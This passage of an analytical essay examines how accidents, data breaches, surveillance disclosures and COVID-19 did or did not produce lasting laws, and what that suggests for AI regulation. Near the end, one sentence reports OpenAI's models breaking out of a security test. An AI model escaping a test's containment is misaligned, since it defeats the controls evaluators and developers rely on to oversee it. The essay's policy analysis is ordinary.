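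A clear culprit may be necessary, but it is not enough. Exxon, BP and Norfolk Southern were all easy to blame. The explosion in West, Texas, is the only case here in which investigators disagreed about the cause, and that doubt gave opponents of the rule an argument.

The record best fits the explanation that accidents change policy when a proposal already exists. Before the accidents that prompted their passage, Congress had worked for years on the subject of the Oil Pollution Act, and both chambers had passed the 2008 rail bill in some form. Several places already had right-to-know laws before Bhopal, and the 1986 nuclear conventions and Germany's phase-out also had earlier texts to build on. Even after the accidents that count as failures, the parts of the response drafted beforehand tended to pass first. East Palestine shows that a bill written quickly after an accident is a poor substitute,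 perhaps because an older bill has already been through years of bargaining.

Six accidents are far too few to settle the matter. Bhopal, Exxon Valdez and Chatsworth led to lasting US federal laws, while Deepwater Horizon, West and East Palestine did not. There are 20 ways to choose three accidents from six, so an irrelevant factor that happened to be present in exactly three cases would have a 1 in 20 chance of matching the successes perfectly. If a researcher tries four such factors, independent of one another, the chance that at least one matches is

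1 − (19/20)⁴ ≈ 0.19,

or almost one in five. The true risk of a false match is probably higher, because anyone who looks for an earlier proposal already knows which accidents led to laws, and will search harder in those cases.

The six accidents also divide by date, with all three successes before 2010 and all three failures in 2010 or later. Congress may simply have become too divided to pass safety laws. One counterexample is the gas leak at Aliso Canyon in California, which began in October 2015 and drove thousands of families from their homes. Eight months later, a Republican-controlled Congress passed a law requiring national standards for underground gas storage, and a Democratic president signed it. The pipeline-safety programme was due for renewal, just as Superfund had been after Bhopal and rail safety after Chatsworth. After East Palestine, the next big transportation bill was more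 than three years away. Campaigners for AI rules might therefore benefit from tracking which laws Congress has to renew, as well as keeping a draft ready.

Safety rules seem to last longer when Congress passes them as laws than when agencies write them. The federal laws in the table have survived, though with delays or temporary weakening. Agencies finished the rules on blowout preventers, chemical plants and oil-train brakes during Obama's last two years, and the next administration weakened or repealed all three. The NRC's reforms after Three Mile Island lasted much longer, but they had support from INPO and from companies that feared another accident. An agency can act without a majority in Congress, but if it takes four years to write a rule, the rule's opponents may be in charge by the time it takes effect.

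A fairer test would start with stalled safety bills instead of famous accidents. Researchers could list every such bill in Congress since 1970, record which ones an accident later made relevant, and compare how often those passed with how often the others did. This would include bills that stayed stalled despite repeated disasters, which a history of successful laws leaves out.

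## Data breaches and surveillance disclosures

When thieves copy a database, they usually do a little harm to a great many people. There is nothing to film, most victims never learn whether the theft harmed them, and another breach is soon in the news. Mierzwinski (2005), a consumer advocate, told the Senate Banking Committee in September 2005 that more than 75 breaches that year had put over 50 million Americans at risk. Breach victims are seldom named and photographed like the people who made it hard for Congress to block drug laws.

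### ChoicePoint and the first notification laws

In April 2002 intruders broke into a California state data centre that held personal information about people on the state payroll, including legislators (*Data Breach Notification Laws*, 2010). Later that year California passed the first state law requiring companies and agencies to tell residents when someone had taken their personal data. The law took effect in July 2003.

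ChoicePoint, a data broker based in Georgia, held about 19 billion public records. Fraudsters set up some 50 fake businesses and obtained profiles of about 145,000 people, InformationWeek reported. ChoicePoint learned of this in October 2004. In February 2005 it wrote only to the 35,000 victims who lived in California, because no other state required notification, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *California Law on ID Theft Seen as Model* (2005). After other states' attorneys general objected, ChoicePoint agreed to notify the remaining 110,000.

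Within days, a Georgia legislator had proposed a bill modelled on California's. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2005) reported that six states had passed notification laws by May and ten more by July. Stevens (2006), in *Data Security*, counted 22 states with data security laws by December. The total reached 47 by early 2015, according to Roll Call's *What's a Data Breach?* (2015), and the last of the 50 states passed its law in 2018. Bingisser (2008) points out in *Data Privacy and Breach Reporting* that most of the laws copied California's.

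Without California's reporting law, ChoicePoint could have kept the fraud quiet, and there would have been no scandal. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) later made ChoicePoint pay $10 million in penalties and $5 million to consumers, a settlement that TeachPrivacy thinks might have been impossible without the law. One state's modest rule turned a hidden harm into a potential focusing event, which led other states to adopt the same rule. Compulsory reports of AI incidents could have a similar effect, even if the reports themselves prevented nothing.

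The notification laws mostly required companies to disclose breaches, much as the chemical right-to-know law of 1986 required them to disclose releases. The economist Sasha Romanosky and colleagues estimated in 2011 that the notification laws had cut identity theft from breaches by about 6 per cent.

### Equifax and Congress

On 7 September 2017 Equifax, one of the three main American credit-reporting companies, announced that hackers had stolen data on 143 million people, including Social Security numbers. It later raised the figure to about 147 million. Equifax had failed to fix a software flaw that the government had warned about. The people affected could not leave Equifax for a competitor, because lenders send it data on borrowers whether or not the borrowers want them to.

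Congress seemed ready to pass a national breach notification law, according to Axios' *After Equifax's mega-breach, nothing changed* (2018), and Senator Chuck Grassley said it was "long past time" for federal security standards. Robert Weissman, president of the campaign group Public Citizen, was more doubtful, telling CNN (2017) four days after the announcement that inertia in Congress worked against protecting consumers. *Congress criticizes Equifax data breach, but tighter regulations aren't likely*, an Associated Press story in The Christian Science Monitor two weeks after the announcement, noted that the new bills had no Republican co-sponsors and that breaches at Target, Yahoo and Home Depot had led to no federal law. In the same story, Chi Chi Wu, a consumer lawyer, thought a measure to make credit freezes free had the best chance of passing. Credit bureaus often charged for a freeze,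 which stops anyone from opening new accounts in a person's name.

The doubters were right, and Wu picked the provision that passed. In May 2018 Congress made credit freezes free, as part of a banking act that also loosened the Dodd-Frank rules for medium-sized banks. American Banker's *D.C. was up in arms over Equifax breach* reported that the general bills died as Congress turned to tax reform and other fights. A few quotations can't show how well people forecast in general, but the accurate forecasts here were based on the record of earlier breaches and on who controlled Congress. Hopes for a sweeping law were based largely on the size of the Equifax breach.

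The breach had mixed effects on bills that were already moving. A House bill to abolish punitive damages against credit-reporting companies stalled. But less than seven weeks after the announcement, the Senate voted 51 to 50 to repeal a rule that protected customers' right to join class actions against financial firms.

In July 2019 Equifax agreed to pay federal and state authorities and its victims at least $575 million. People who already had credit monitoring could claim up to $125 in cash, but the settlement set aside only $31 million for those payments. That would pay the full amount to

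$31,000,000 ÷ $125 = 248,000 people,

or 0.17 per cent of the victims. Within days the FTC was urging people to take free monitoring instead. By December about 15 million people, a tenth of those eligible, had filed claims of some kind.

Congress has not passed a general law on privacy or breach notification, although narrower federal rules cover health records, banks and listed companies. Quinlan (2026), in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, describes three recent attempts. The bills of 2022 and 2024 had support from both parties but never reached a floor vote in either chamber. House Republicans introduced the third, the SECURE Data Act, in April 2026. It would replace 22 state laws with one national standard, according to *US Privacy Bill Clash Over AI and Data Protection* (2026). Democrats objected at a hearing in June that it would remove stronger state protections. In September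 a privacy expert told Quinlan that the chance of any such law passing that year was "vanishingly small".

### What customers and investors did

People say they will punish companies that lose their data. In a survey by the security company Vercara, 75 per cent of American consumers said they would stop buying from a brand after a cyber incident (cited in Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, 2025, *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News*).

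Far fewer customers leave a company after a data breach than predicted. For *Consumer Attitudes Toward Data Breach Notifications and Loss of Personal Information*, published by the research organisation RAND, Ablon, Heaton and colleagues (2016) asked a nationally representative sample of Americans what they had done after learning of a breach. Only 11 per cent had stopped dealing with the company, and 77 per cent were highly satisfied with how it had responded. Sixty-two per cent had accepted an offer of free credit monitoring. About a third said the breach had cost them nothing, and among the rest the median cost was $500.

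The gap of 64 percentage points is only a rough measure of how far intentions exceed actions, because the two surveys asked different questions years apart and Vercara sells protection against attacks. The true share of customers who leave may be lower than 11 per cent, since RAND's figures miss people who threw away the notification letter and forgot it. Research on focalism would predict such a gap, because a real customer also thinks about prices and the trouble of switching.

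People seem to react more to direct notice of a breach than to news about it. Vyacheslav Mikhed and Michael Vogan of the Philadelphia Federal Reserve studied what happened after hackers stole tax records from South Carolina's revenue department in 2012. An unusually large share of the victims quickly signed up for fraud protection, while people who had only seen the news coverage hardly reacted. By contrast, households bought more insurance after seeing a nearby flood on television. Even victims often do nothing if protection takes effort. When Yixin Zou and colleagues interviewed 24 Americans after the Equifax breach, most understood the risk, but few had frozen their credit.

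Researchers measure investors' reactions with event studies, which calculate

abnormal return = actual return − return expected from the wider market's movement.

Event studies add up the abnormal returns over a few days around the news. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali examined 776 incidents at listed American companies between 2012 and 2022, and found an average loss in market value of $309 million on the day of the report. Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, in *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, found an average fall of 0.89 per cent over the same years. But the effect was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for incidents that made all share prices more volatile and for similar companies' shares moving together. Data breaches were an exception, with an average fall of 1.3 per cent.

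Such falls may not last. *Do security breaches matter?*, which covers 2005 to 2017, found that shares typically dipped just before the media reported a breach and often more than recovered just afterwards. Equifax's shares, however, fell by about a third in eight days and took roughly two years to recover. A loss of about 1 per cent gives most companies little reason to spend heavily on security, although Tosun's *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity* found that attacks affected companies' policies for up to five years.

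### Two findings about Snowden

On 6 June 2013 newspapers began publishing details of PRISM, a programme through which the US National Security Agency (NSA) obtained data from large internet companies. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked the details. Two studies of how people behaved afterwards seem to contradict each other.

In *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden*, Preibusch (2015) compared Americans' online activity in the three weeks before the Snowden story with the 30 weeks after it. Views of Wikipedia's article on privacy rose by 23 per cent but had fallen back by the second week. The share of Bing users who searched for "privacy" rose by at most 0.003 percentage points in the first week, whereas the share who searched for the new royal baby rose by 1.5 points on the day of his birth. The number of Americans using Tor, which hides a person's location and browsing, rose by up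 to 10 per cent, or 15,000 people, but only in weeks three to five.

Media coverage of the story stayed high throughout, so other news cannot have displaced it. Searches for "privacy" rose more in two later weeks, when the media reported that Facebook and Google had removed privacy features. People may have reacted more to a change in a product they used than to a secret programme that might never affect them.

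Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, counted monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as "dirty bomb", from January 2012 to August 2014. The statistical model was

views = β₀ + β₁ × months since the start + β₂ × after June 2013 + β₃ × months since June 2013.

The third term is 0 before the disclosures and 1 afterwards, so β₂ measures a sudden drop, while β₃ measures a change in the trend. Penney found that monthly views dropped immediately by about 694,000, or 24 per cent. They had been growing by about 41,000 each month before the disclosures, and afterwards they fell by 26,000 each month.

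The sudden drop is better supported than the long decline. All English Wikipedia traffic fell by 15 per cent that June, so about 9 percentage points of the drop remain to be explained, but articles on security agencies and infrastructure showed no significant effect. The long decline appears only when Penney leaves out the article on Hamas. Penney had good reason to leave it out, since wars in Gaza had raised its readership from about 72,000 views in an ordinary month to 1.2 million in July 2014.

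Penney's data also left out Wikipedia views on phones, which were about a third of all views according to *Wikipedia's traffic statistics understated by nearly one-third* (The ed17 and Tony1, 2014). *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (The Signpost, 2017) notes that phones were gradually replacing computers at the time. This could explain some of the long decline, but a gradual shift would not cause a sudden drop in one group of articles.

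The studies differ mainly because Preibusch looked for people taking active steps, such as installing Tor, while Penney looked for people avoiding certain articles. Tor takes time to install and slows browsing, but skipping an article takes no effort. Someone could lose interest in Snowden within two weeks and change no settings, yet still hesitate to look up dirty bombs a year later. Penney also followed readers for about twice as long after the disclosures.

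People again report more action in surveys than the records show. WFDD reported that Pew researchers found in 2015 that 87 per cent of American adults had heard of the surveillance programmes. About a third of those, or roughly 29 per cent of all adults, had taken at least one step to hide or shield their information. Some steps, such as changing social media settings, would not have appeared in Preibusch's data, so the comparison is inexact.

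A forecaster could not have predicted what Congress would do from any of this behaviour. Americans were almost evenly divided in 2014 over whether the leaks had served the public interest, according to Pew Research Center's *The state of privacy in post-Snowden America*. Yet in June 2015 Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. An appeals court had just ruled the programme unlawful and its legal basis was expiring, so Congress could not ignore the subject. PRISM relied on a different provision, which Congress renewed in 2018 and 2024.

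### Cambridge Analytica

In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz. Facebook later put the number at up to 87 million. The slogan "delete Facebook" spread widely, and a co-founder of WhatsApp, which Facebook owned, repeated it. Commentators predicted that users would leave in large numbers. That April the research firm Creative Strategies surveyed 1,000 Americans, and 9 per cent said they had deleted their Facebook accounts.

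About 184 million people in the United States and Canada used Facebook every day at the end of 2017. If 9 per cent had left, Facebook would have lost almost 17 million daily users there. Instead it reported 185 million in each of the next two quarters. Worldwide, monthly users rose from 2.13 billion to 2.32 billion during 2018. Some people may have deleted their accounts and come back, or may have been infrequent users to begin with. Facebook's figures also count visits rather than time spent, so use could have fallen without affecting them. Edison Research's annual survey found that the share of Americans over 11 who used Facebook fell from 67 to 62 per cent between early 2017 and early 2018, before the scandal.

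The scandal had more effect on the law. Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, had proposed a state privacy law in 2017 and was already collecting signatures to put it to California's voters. Facebook had given $200,000 to the campaign against the measure but stopped supporting that campaign in April 2018. Mactaggart submitted about 629,000 signatures, far more than the 366,000 required. He offered to withdraw the measure if legislators passed a similar law by 28 June, and they passed one that day with no votes against. Companies disliked the bill, but legislators could amend it much more easily than a law approved by voters.

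The California Consumer Privacy Act mentions Cambridge Analytica by name. The scandal probably weakened opposition and made a unanimous vote easier, but the proposal and the deadline came from the ballot measure. The scandal had even less influence on the General Data Protection Regulation, which the European Union adopted in 2016 and which took effect in May 2018.

### Has anyone measured breach fatigue?

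Axios observed in 2018 that cybersecurity has about one event a year that is supposed to change everything, and that none of them does. Many people conclude that the public has become numb. Strictly speaking, breach fatigue means that people respond less to a breach because of earlier ones. RAND's figure of 11 per cent cannot show this because it comes from a single survey, and people may never have cared very much.

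The closest tests of fatigue concern investors, and their results conflict. A researcher at the website Comparitech told ThinkAdvisor (2017) that recent breaches had hurt share prices less than those before 2011, which he called a "bed of nails effect". Maréchal and colleagues found no such trend between 2012 and 2022. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali found that investors reacted more strongly after 2015, when the US government disclosed the theft of 22 million records from its personnel office. They also found that companies lost less after a repeat attack than after their first. That could be fatigue, but investors may already have lowered their valuation of the company or believed that it had improved its security.

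The idea that consumers react less with each new data breach, often called breach fatigue, is largely untested. Hanbyul Choi and colleagues reported in 2018 that internet users who felt weary and cynical about privacy did less to protect it. But they measured those feelings at only one moment, so their finding does not show that repeated breaches caused them. Researchers could test this better by following the same people through their first, second and fifth breach notices and recording how many accept free monitoring each time. People do not always react less to repeated shocks. For example, purchases of flood insurance jumped again after a second flood.

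### Fifty legislatures and one Congress

| Event | Main binding rule | Months to rule | Furthest stage | Status now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChoicePoint, 2005 | State breach-notification laws | 3 for the first six | Survival | In force in all 50 states |
| Snowden, 2013 | End of bulk collection of phone records | 24 | Survival | Programme closed; PRISM's legal basis renewed in 2018 and 2024 |
| Equifax, 2017 | Free credit freezes | 8 | Survival | In force; no general federal breach law |
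| Cambridge Analytica, 2018 | California Consumer Privacy Act | 3 | Survival | In force; voters strengthened it in 2020 |

All four events led to rules that lasted, although the harm was thin and most people changed their behaviour little. The two federal rules were narrow, while the state laws applied to businesses of nearly every kind. One reason is that the states offer campaigners many more chances. If each of 50 legislatures independently had a 5 per cent chance of passing a privacy law in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is

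1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92.

Congress, with the same 5 per cent chance of acting, would usually do nothing. Real legislatures are not independent, but this helps campaigners further because other states can copy the first state's law.

Privacy also competes with other issues for legislators' attention. David Saunders, a privacy lawyer, told Quinlan that Congress was unlikely to put privacy ahead of the economy, immigration or national security. California's legislators had competing issues too in 2018, but they also had a deadline and a ballot measure that businesses feared more than the legislators' bill.

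A federal law has become harder to pass because states have passed their own. Companies want Congress to replace the differing state laws, while legislators from California and other states with strong laws refuse to give them up. A similar dispute held up oil-spill legislation until the Exxon Valdez ran aground, but no data breach has yet led Congress to settle this one.

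## Pandemics

COVID-19 was a far bigger shock than any oil spill or data breach, but it did not bring a correspondingly large and lasting change in policy. Governments have recorded about seven million deaths from the disease, and the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that the true toll was close to 15 million by the end of 2021. Governments spent trillions of dollars and closed schools, borders and most shops, but nearly all of this was meant to get people through the crisis. They did much less to prevent the next pandemic, and some of the most durable new laws made it harder for officials to respond to one.

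### Was it a focusing event?

DeLeo and colleagues compared the pandemic with each part of Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It fit the definition in being rare and plainly harmful, but it built up over weeks and harmed people everywhere rather than in one area or community. Officials also learned of it before the public did. Chinese authorities reported a cluster of infections on 31 December 2019, and American health agencies were preparing tests within days, but widespread news coverage began only in February and March.

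COVID-19 dominated the news and congressional agenda as completely as any sudden disaster. The researchers counted mentions of new diseases in the *New York Times* and the *Congressional Record* in each quarter from 1995 to 2020. A rise of one standard deviation in COVID-19 cases, about 1.7 million, was associated with roughly 70 per cent more entries in the *Congressional Record* and over 300 per cent more newspaper stories. For bird flu, a rise of one standard deviation was only about eight human cases, but it was associated with 32 per cent more entries in the *Congressional Record*. Congress therefore paid far more attention to each case of bird flu, which suggests that attention depends heavily on how new and frightening a disease seems. The COVID-19 figures cover only the pandemic's first nine months, so they don't show how long attention lasted.

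In Gallup's polls, 45 per cent of Americans named the coronavirus as the country's most important problem in April 2020, but hardly anyone did by 2023.

A long crisis gives campaigners several policy windows, but it also keeps legislators busy. Between March and June 2020, members of Congress mostly worked from home, and every vote they returned for was on COVID-19 legislation. DeLeo and colleagues suspected that remote work slowed learning, because members had fewer chances to exchange ideas informally.

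### Emergency laws and vaccines

Congress passed 11 laws in response to COVID-19 between 6 March and 14 August 2020. The first, worth $8.3 billion, took two days from introduction to signature. The largest authorised $2 trillion for payments to households, loans to small businesses, and funding for hospitals. DeLeo and colleagues found that none of the 11 changed existing policies or institutions to prevent a similar crisis.

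Most of this relief was designed to be temporary. An expanded tax credit for parents lapsed after 2021, and the federal public-health emergency ended in May 2023. Calling this a rollback would be misleading, because Congress had never promised to keep paying after the emergency.

Vaccines were the greatest success of the emergency response. British regulators authorised the first messenger-RNA vaccine on 2 December 2020, less than 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year of use, although a later study led by John Ioannidis estimated that they had prevented about 2.5 million up to 2024. Even this success relied on earlier preparation. Scientists had worked on messenger RNA for decades, and the United States already had an agency, the Biomedical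 Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), for developing vaccines against new threats.

### Behavioural fatigue

In early March 2020, Italy closed its schools and restricted travel while Britain waited. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told reporters on 9 March that people would tire of restrictions if the government imposed them too early, a worry that became known as "behavioural fatigue". A week later, more than 600 behavioural scientists signed an open letter asking what evidence the government had for it, and members of the government's own behavioural advisory group said the idea had not come from them. The forecast could not be checked precisely because nobody had said how quickly or how far compliance would fall.

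The British government ordered a lockdown on 23 March 2020. In a YouGov poll the next day, 93 per cent of Britons supported it. University College London's COVID-19 Social Study surveyed more than 70,000 adults, and nearly all reported following most of the rules that spring. In January 2021, during England's third lockdown, about 96 per cent still reported doing so. These participants were volunteers, who may be unusually conscientious, and people tend to overstate how well they obey rules. But even these data should have shown a collapse in compliance within weeks, which would have justified delaying the lockdown, if one had happened.

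Some fatigue did appear over longer periods. In surveys from 14 countries between March and December 2020, Anna Petherick and colleagues found that people gradually kept less distance from one another but became more likely to wear masks, which took less effort. Britain's worst compliance was with self-isolation, and it seems to have had a different cause. Louise Smith and colleagues reported in 2021 that only 43 per cent of people with symptoms said they had fully isolated. Those in financial hardship or with a dependent child were less likely to do so, which suggests that many could not afford to stay at home or had nobody to help them.

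Britain's public inquiry into the pandemic concluded in November 2025 that the idea of behavioural fatigue had no grounding in behavioural science and had done harm. The inquiry cited modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England during the first wave. The expectation that people would tire of restrictions was only one of several reasons for the delay, so not all of those deaths can be attributed to a bad forecast. After an AI accident, officials might similarly hesitate to switch off a popular service because they expect, with little evidence, that the public would resist losing it.

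### Preparedness as a permanent priority

Many people expected the pandemic to make preparedness a permanent priority. In early 2021 DeLeo and colleagues thought Congress would probably reform public health once the crisis receded, perhaps on the scale of the changes after September 11. In September 2021 Eric Lander, President Biden's science adviser, compared the administration's preparedness plan to the Apollo moon programme.

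The administration asked for $30 billion over four years in March 2021, $65.3 billion over seven to ten years that September, and $88.2 billion over five years in March 2022. Congress funded none of these plans, but in December 2022 it created a permanent White House office for pandemic preparedness and made future directors of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) subject to Senate confirmation. By mid-2025 the office had almost no staff. The forecast of reform was right that Congress would act but greatly overestimated how much it would do.

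Annual budgets look better, at least until 2026. The table combines the amounts Congress approved for 2020, just before the pandemic, with later figures from *FY 2027 President's Budget Request*, a summary by the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the federal preparedness agency.

| Programme | 2020 | 2025 | 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA, which helps companies develop vaccines and treatments | $562 million | $1,015 million | $1,050 million | $654 million |
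| Project BioShield, which buys them for emergencies | $735 million | $825 million | $850 million | $725 million |

BARDA's budget rose by

(1,050 − 562) ÷ 562 ≈ 0.87,

or 87 per cent, between 2020 and 2026. Prices rose by about a quarter over the same period, so the real increase was roughly 50 per cent. That is a substantial gain for an agency few voters have heard of. If Congress agreed to the 2027 request, however, BARDA would have less money in real terms than before the pandemic.

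The request would cut ASPR by $356 million in total and eliminate its $240 million programme for preparing hospitals, according to AABB's *President Trump Proposes Cuts to HHS Funding in 2027 Budget* (2026). It would also end funding for the Medical Reserve Corps, which has more than 260,000 volunteers. The health department had already cancelled 22 messenger-RNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million in August 2025, and *Moving Backward on Biodefense?* (Feller, 2025) reported that the CDC's workforce had shrunk by 25 per cent.

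CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* reports that the agencies proposed $33.2 billion for BARDA over three years. At 2026 funding levels, BARDA would receive $5.3 billion over that period, less than a sixth of the proposal. (The $5.3 billion is more than BARDA's own budget line would suggest, perhaps because it includes Project BioShield.) The gap shows how far preparedness is from being the priority that people predicted, though it does not prove that the budget is too small, since agencies usually want more money.

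### Panic and neglect

Before COVID-19, public-health experts already called this pattern a cycle of panic and neglect. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, Congress provided more than $7 billion, mainly for vaccines. The government also handed out tens of millions of protective masks from the national stockpile and largely failed to replace them, so hospitals ran short in 2020.

The Ebola epidemic that began in 2014 killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa and two in the United States. Congress approved $5.4 billion that December to fight it. When the Zika virus spread in 2016 and Congress was slow to provide money, the White House took more than $500 million from the Ebola funds. The White House had also created a global health security team after the Ebola epidemic, but President Trump's national security adviser dissolved it in 2018.

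Governments and foundations did make some preparations between outbreaks. They responded to Ebola by founding the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations in 2017, and it helped to fund several COVID-19 vaccines three years later.

Bird flu led to more lasting changes in American law than either of these larger outbreaks, although it never infected more than 120 people in a year. In 2005 Congress protected vaccine makers from many lawsuits, and in 2006 it created BARDA and the agency that became ASPR. DeLeo and colleagues suggest that policymakers have time to prepare for a threat that builds up slowly, but must spend their time on relief during a full pandemic. Galanis and colleagues similarly argue that the worst disasters can leave governments least able to work on prevention. Hurricane Katrina also influenced the new laws, because it had just exposed serious weaknesses in emergency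 planning. Small outbreaks do not reliably bring reform, and American policymakers paid little attention to repeated Ebola outbreaks in the 1990s and 2000s.

### The WHO agreement

In March 2021 more than 20 national leaders called for a treaty on pandemics. WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, after more than three years of negotiations. They reached agreement by leaving out the hardest part, an annex on sharing pathogens and the products that companies develop from them. Countries cannot sign the agreement until the annex is finished, and 60 must ratify it before it takes effect.

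Several developing countries, especially in Africa, want guaranteed access to the vaccines and treatments that result from any data they share on a dangerous virus. European countries with large pharmaceutical industries fear that compulsory sharing would discourage research. Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline and gave themselves up to another year, as Free Malaysia Today's *WHO states strike deal to extend talks on pandemic treaty* (2026) reports. South Africa's representative warned that "a hollow annex is worse than no annex". Helen Clark, a former New Zealand prime minister who co-chaired a review of the pandemic response, thought the agreement might still be two to three years from taking effect.

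In September one of the agreement's architects warned that the talks could lose momentum, according to Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026). News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) reports that on 13 November, after two weeks of talks in Geneva, Brazil's ambassador described considerable progress on both access and benefit-sharing. Member states now aim to finish the annex before their May 2027 assembly.

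Governments found it easier to amend existing rules. In June 2024 they agreed changes to the International Health Regulations, which oblige countries to report dangerous outbreaks. The changes have bound most countries since September 2025. Countries had last overhauled the regulations after SARS, which killed fewer than 800 people. The pandemic clearly met two of the five conditions that favour a treaty, because WHO already existed and the harm crossed borders. But governments disagreed about the cause, the main powers did not want to cooperate, and nobody had a ready solution for sharing vaccines. This fits the view that outcomes depend on conditions, though knowing how slowly the talks went could bias anyone scoring the conditions now.

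The United States will not be part of the agreement. President Trump announced in January 2025 that it would leave WHO, and it did so a year later. CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) gives WHO's handling of COVID-19 as a main reason. It accuses the organisation of declaring an emergency too late, praising China despite evidence that the country had suppressed information, and dismissing the possibility that scientists created the virus. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Ronald Nahass, president of the Infectious Diseases Society of America, called the withdrawal "scientifically reckless". In response to the same pandemic, WHO's supporters wanted to give it a stronger treaty and its opponents wanted to leave it, much as mass shootings prompt bills both to tighten and to loosen gun laws.

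### Rules on risky research

Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether the COVID-19 virus spread naturally from animals or escaped from a laboratory. The answer affects whether limits on the wildlife trade or limits on gain-of-function research would address the cause.

On 20 July 2026 the White House approved a policy that ends federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It replaces a 2024 policy that relied on closer oversight. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* says the new policy was due to start in mid-November. A government board will review proposed studies, and officials will consider whether to extend the limits to privately funded work. The American Society for Microbiology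 objected that the broadly defined categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules think the wording is too vague.

A second policy, issued on 5 November 2026, covers synthetic DNA, which somebody could use to build a dangerous virus. Federally funded scientists will have to buy it from suppliers that check their customers and screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA. A scientist who breaks the rules could lose federal funding for up to five years. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* praises these penalties but points out that private laboratories are exempt and that a later administration could revise the policy. Bipartisan bills would cover the whole market, but Congress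 has not passed them.

In 2022 Soares complained that campaigners had achieved approximately nothing on such research. That is no longer true of the United States, but the rules came more than six years after the pandemic began, and only after people who believed in the laboratory explanation had taken office. They also fall far short of the worldwide ban Soares had in mind.

### Laws that narrowed public-health powers

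COVID-19 became a partisan issue in the United States within months. In July 2020 the Pew Research Center found that 85 per cent of Democrats but 46 per cent of Republicans considered it a major threat to public health. Legislators in many states came to see health officials' orders as a greater danger than the virus. The *Washington Post* reported that by early 2023 at least 30 states, nearly all with Republican legislatures, had passed laws limiting public-health powers.

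In May 2021 Pennsylvania's voters changed the state constitution so that a governor's emergency declaration ends after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. Ohio's legislature gave itself the power to cancel health orders. In 2025 Idaho barred most businesses and schools from requiring vaccination or other medical treatment. These laws will make a rapid response harder if the next disease is deadlier, though a defender could reasonably say that they restored democratic control over decisions that affected everyone's daily life.

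The table counts months from March 2020, when WHO first described the outbreak as a pandemic.

| Response | Months to adoption | Furthest stage | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US relief laws | Less than 1 | Enforcement | Mostly expired as planned |
| Pennsylvania's limit on emergency powers | 14 | Survival | In force |
| White House preparedness office | 33 | Enforcement | Created by law; almost unstaffed by mid-2025 |
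| Changes to the International Health Regulations | 51 | Adopted rule | In force for most countries; rejected by the United States |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | 62 | Proposed rule | Adopted by the assembly but not yet binding |
| US limits on gain-of-function funding | 76 | Adopted rule | Due to start in mid-November 2026 |
| US DNA-screening policy | 80 | Adopted rule | Full force planned for October 2027 |

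### What the pandemic implies for AI

The record of bird flu and SARS suggests that bigger disasters do not reliably lead to more prevention. This weakens the sceptical argument that, because millions of deaths from Covid-19 did not produce a binding treaty in more than six years, an AI incident that kills nobody will achieve even less.

The pandemic gives less reason to expect lasting agreement after an AI accident. People disagreed about the origin of the virus, and their views of the danger came to follow party lines. The cause of an AI accident may be easier to establish if the company releases its records. The backlash could also differ, because pandemic restrictions disrupted nearly everyone's life, whereas rules on testing AI models would fall on a few developers. Voters would have less to resent, but those developers would have more reason to lobby. If governments shut down AI services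 that people use every day, the reaction might be more like the one to lockdowns.

Optimists can point to how quickly governments acted on Covid-19 once they accepted that it was an emergency. They ordered people to stay at home, paid their wages and bought vaccines before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Some improvements have lasted. The CDC began a national programme in September 2020 to look for the virus in sewage, which can reveal an outbreak before many people seek medical care. Britain set up a permanent health security agency in 2021, and the World Bank has run a fund for preparedness in poorer countries since 2022. These precedents would be encouraging if an AI emergency called for quick and expensive action.

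Pandemic precedents are less encouraging if preventive rules have to be in place before the next incident. When the COVID-19 pandemic began, OpenAI had not yet released GPT-3, a language model that could write fluent paragraphs but little reliable code. By the time the White House restricted funding for gain-of-function research in July 2026, OpenAI's models were breaking out of a security test. If rules took as long to follow an AI accident, they might apply to systems that developers had already replaced several times.

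Fear of AI may now be prompting some of the biosecurity work that the memory of COVID-19 did not. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* reports that the administration is reviving this work, years after it cut the departments responsible, because of growing concern that AI could help people carry out biological attacks. As with bird flu, officials are preparing for an event that has not happened.

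## Driverless-car crashes, chatbot harms and other early AI incidents

Driverless cars offer a rare chance to compare a published forecast of how people would react to AI accidents with what happened. In 2017, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan noted in *Psychological roadblocks to the adoption of self-driving vehicles* that every major news organisation had covered the death of a driver using Tesla's Autopilot in May 2016. None of the other 40,200 deaths on American roads that year received as much coverage. The researchers expected an even larger reaction the first time a driverless car killed a pedestrian or a child.

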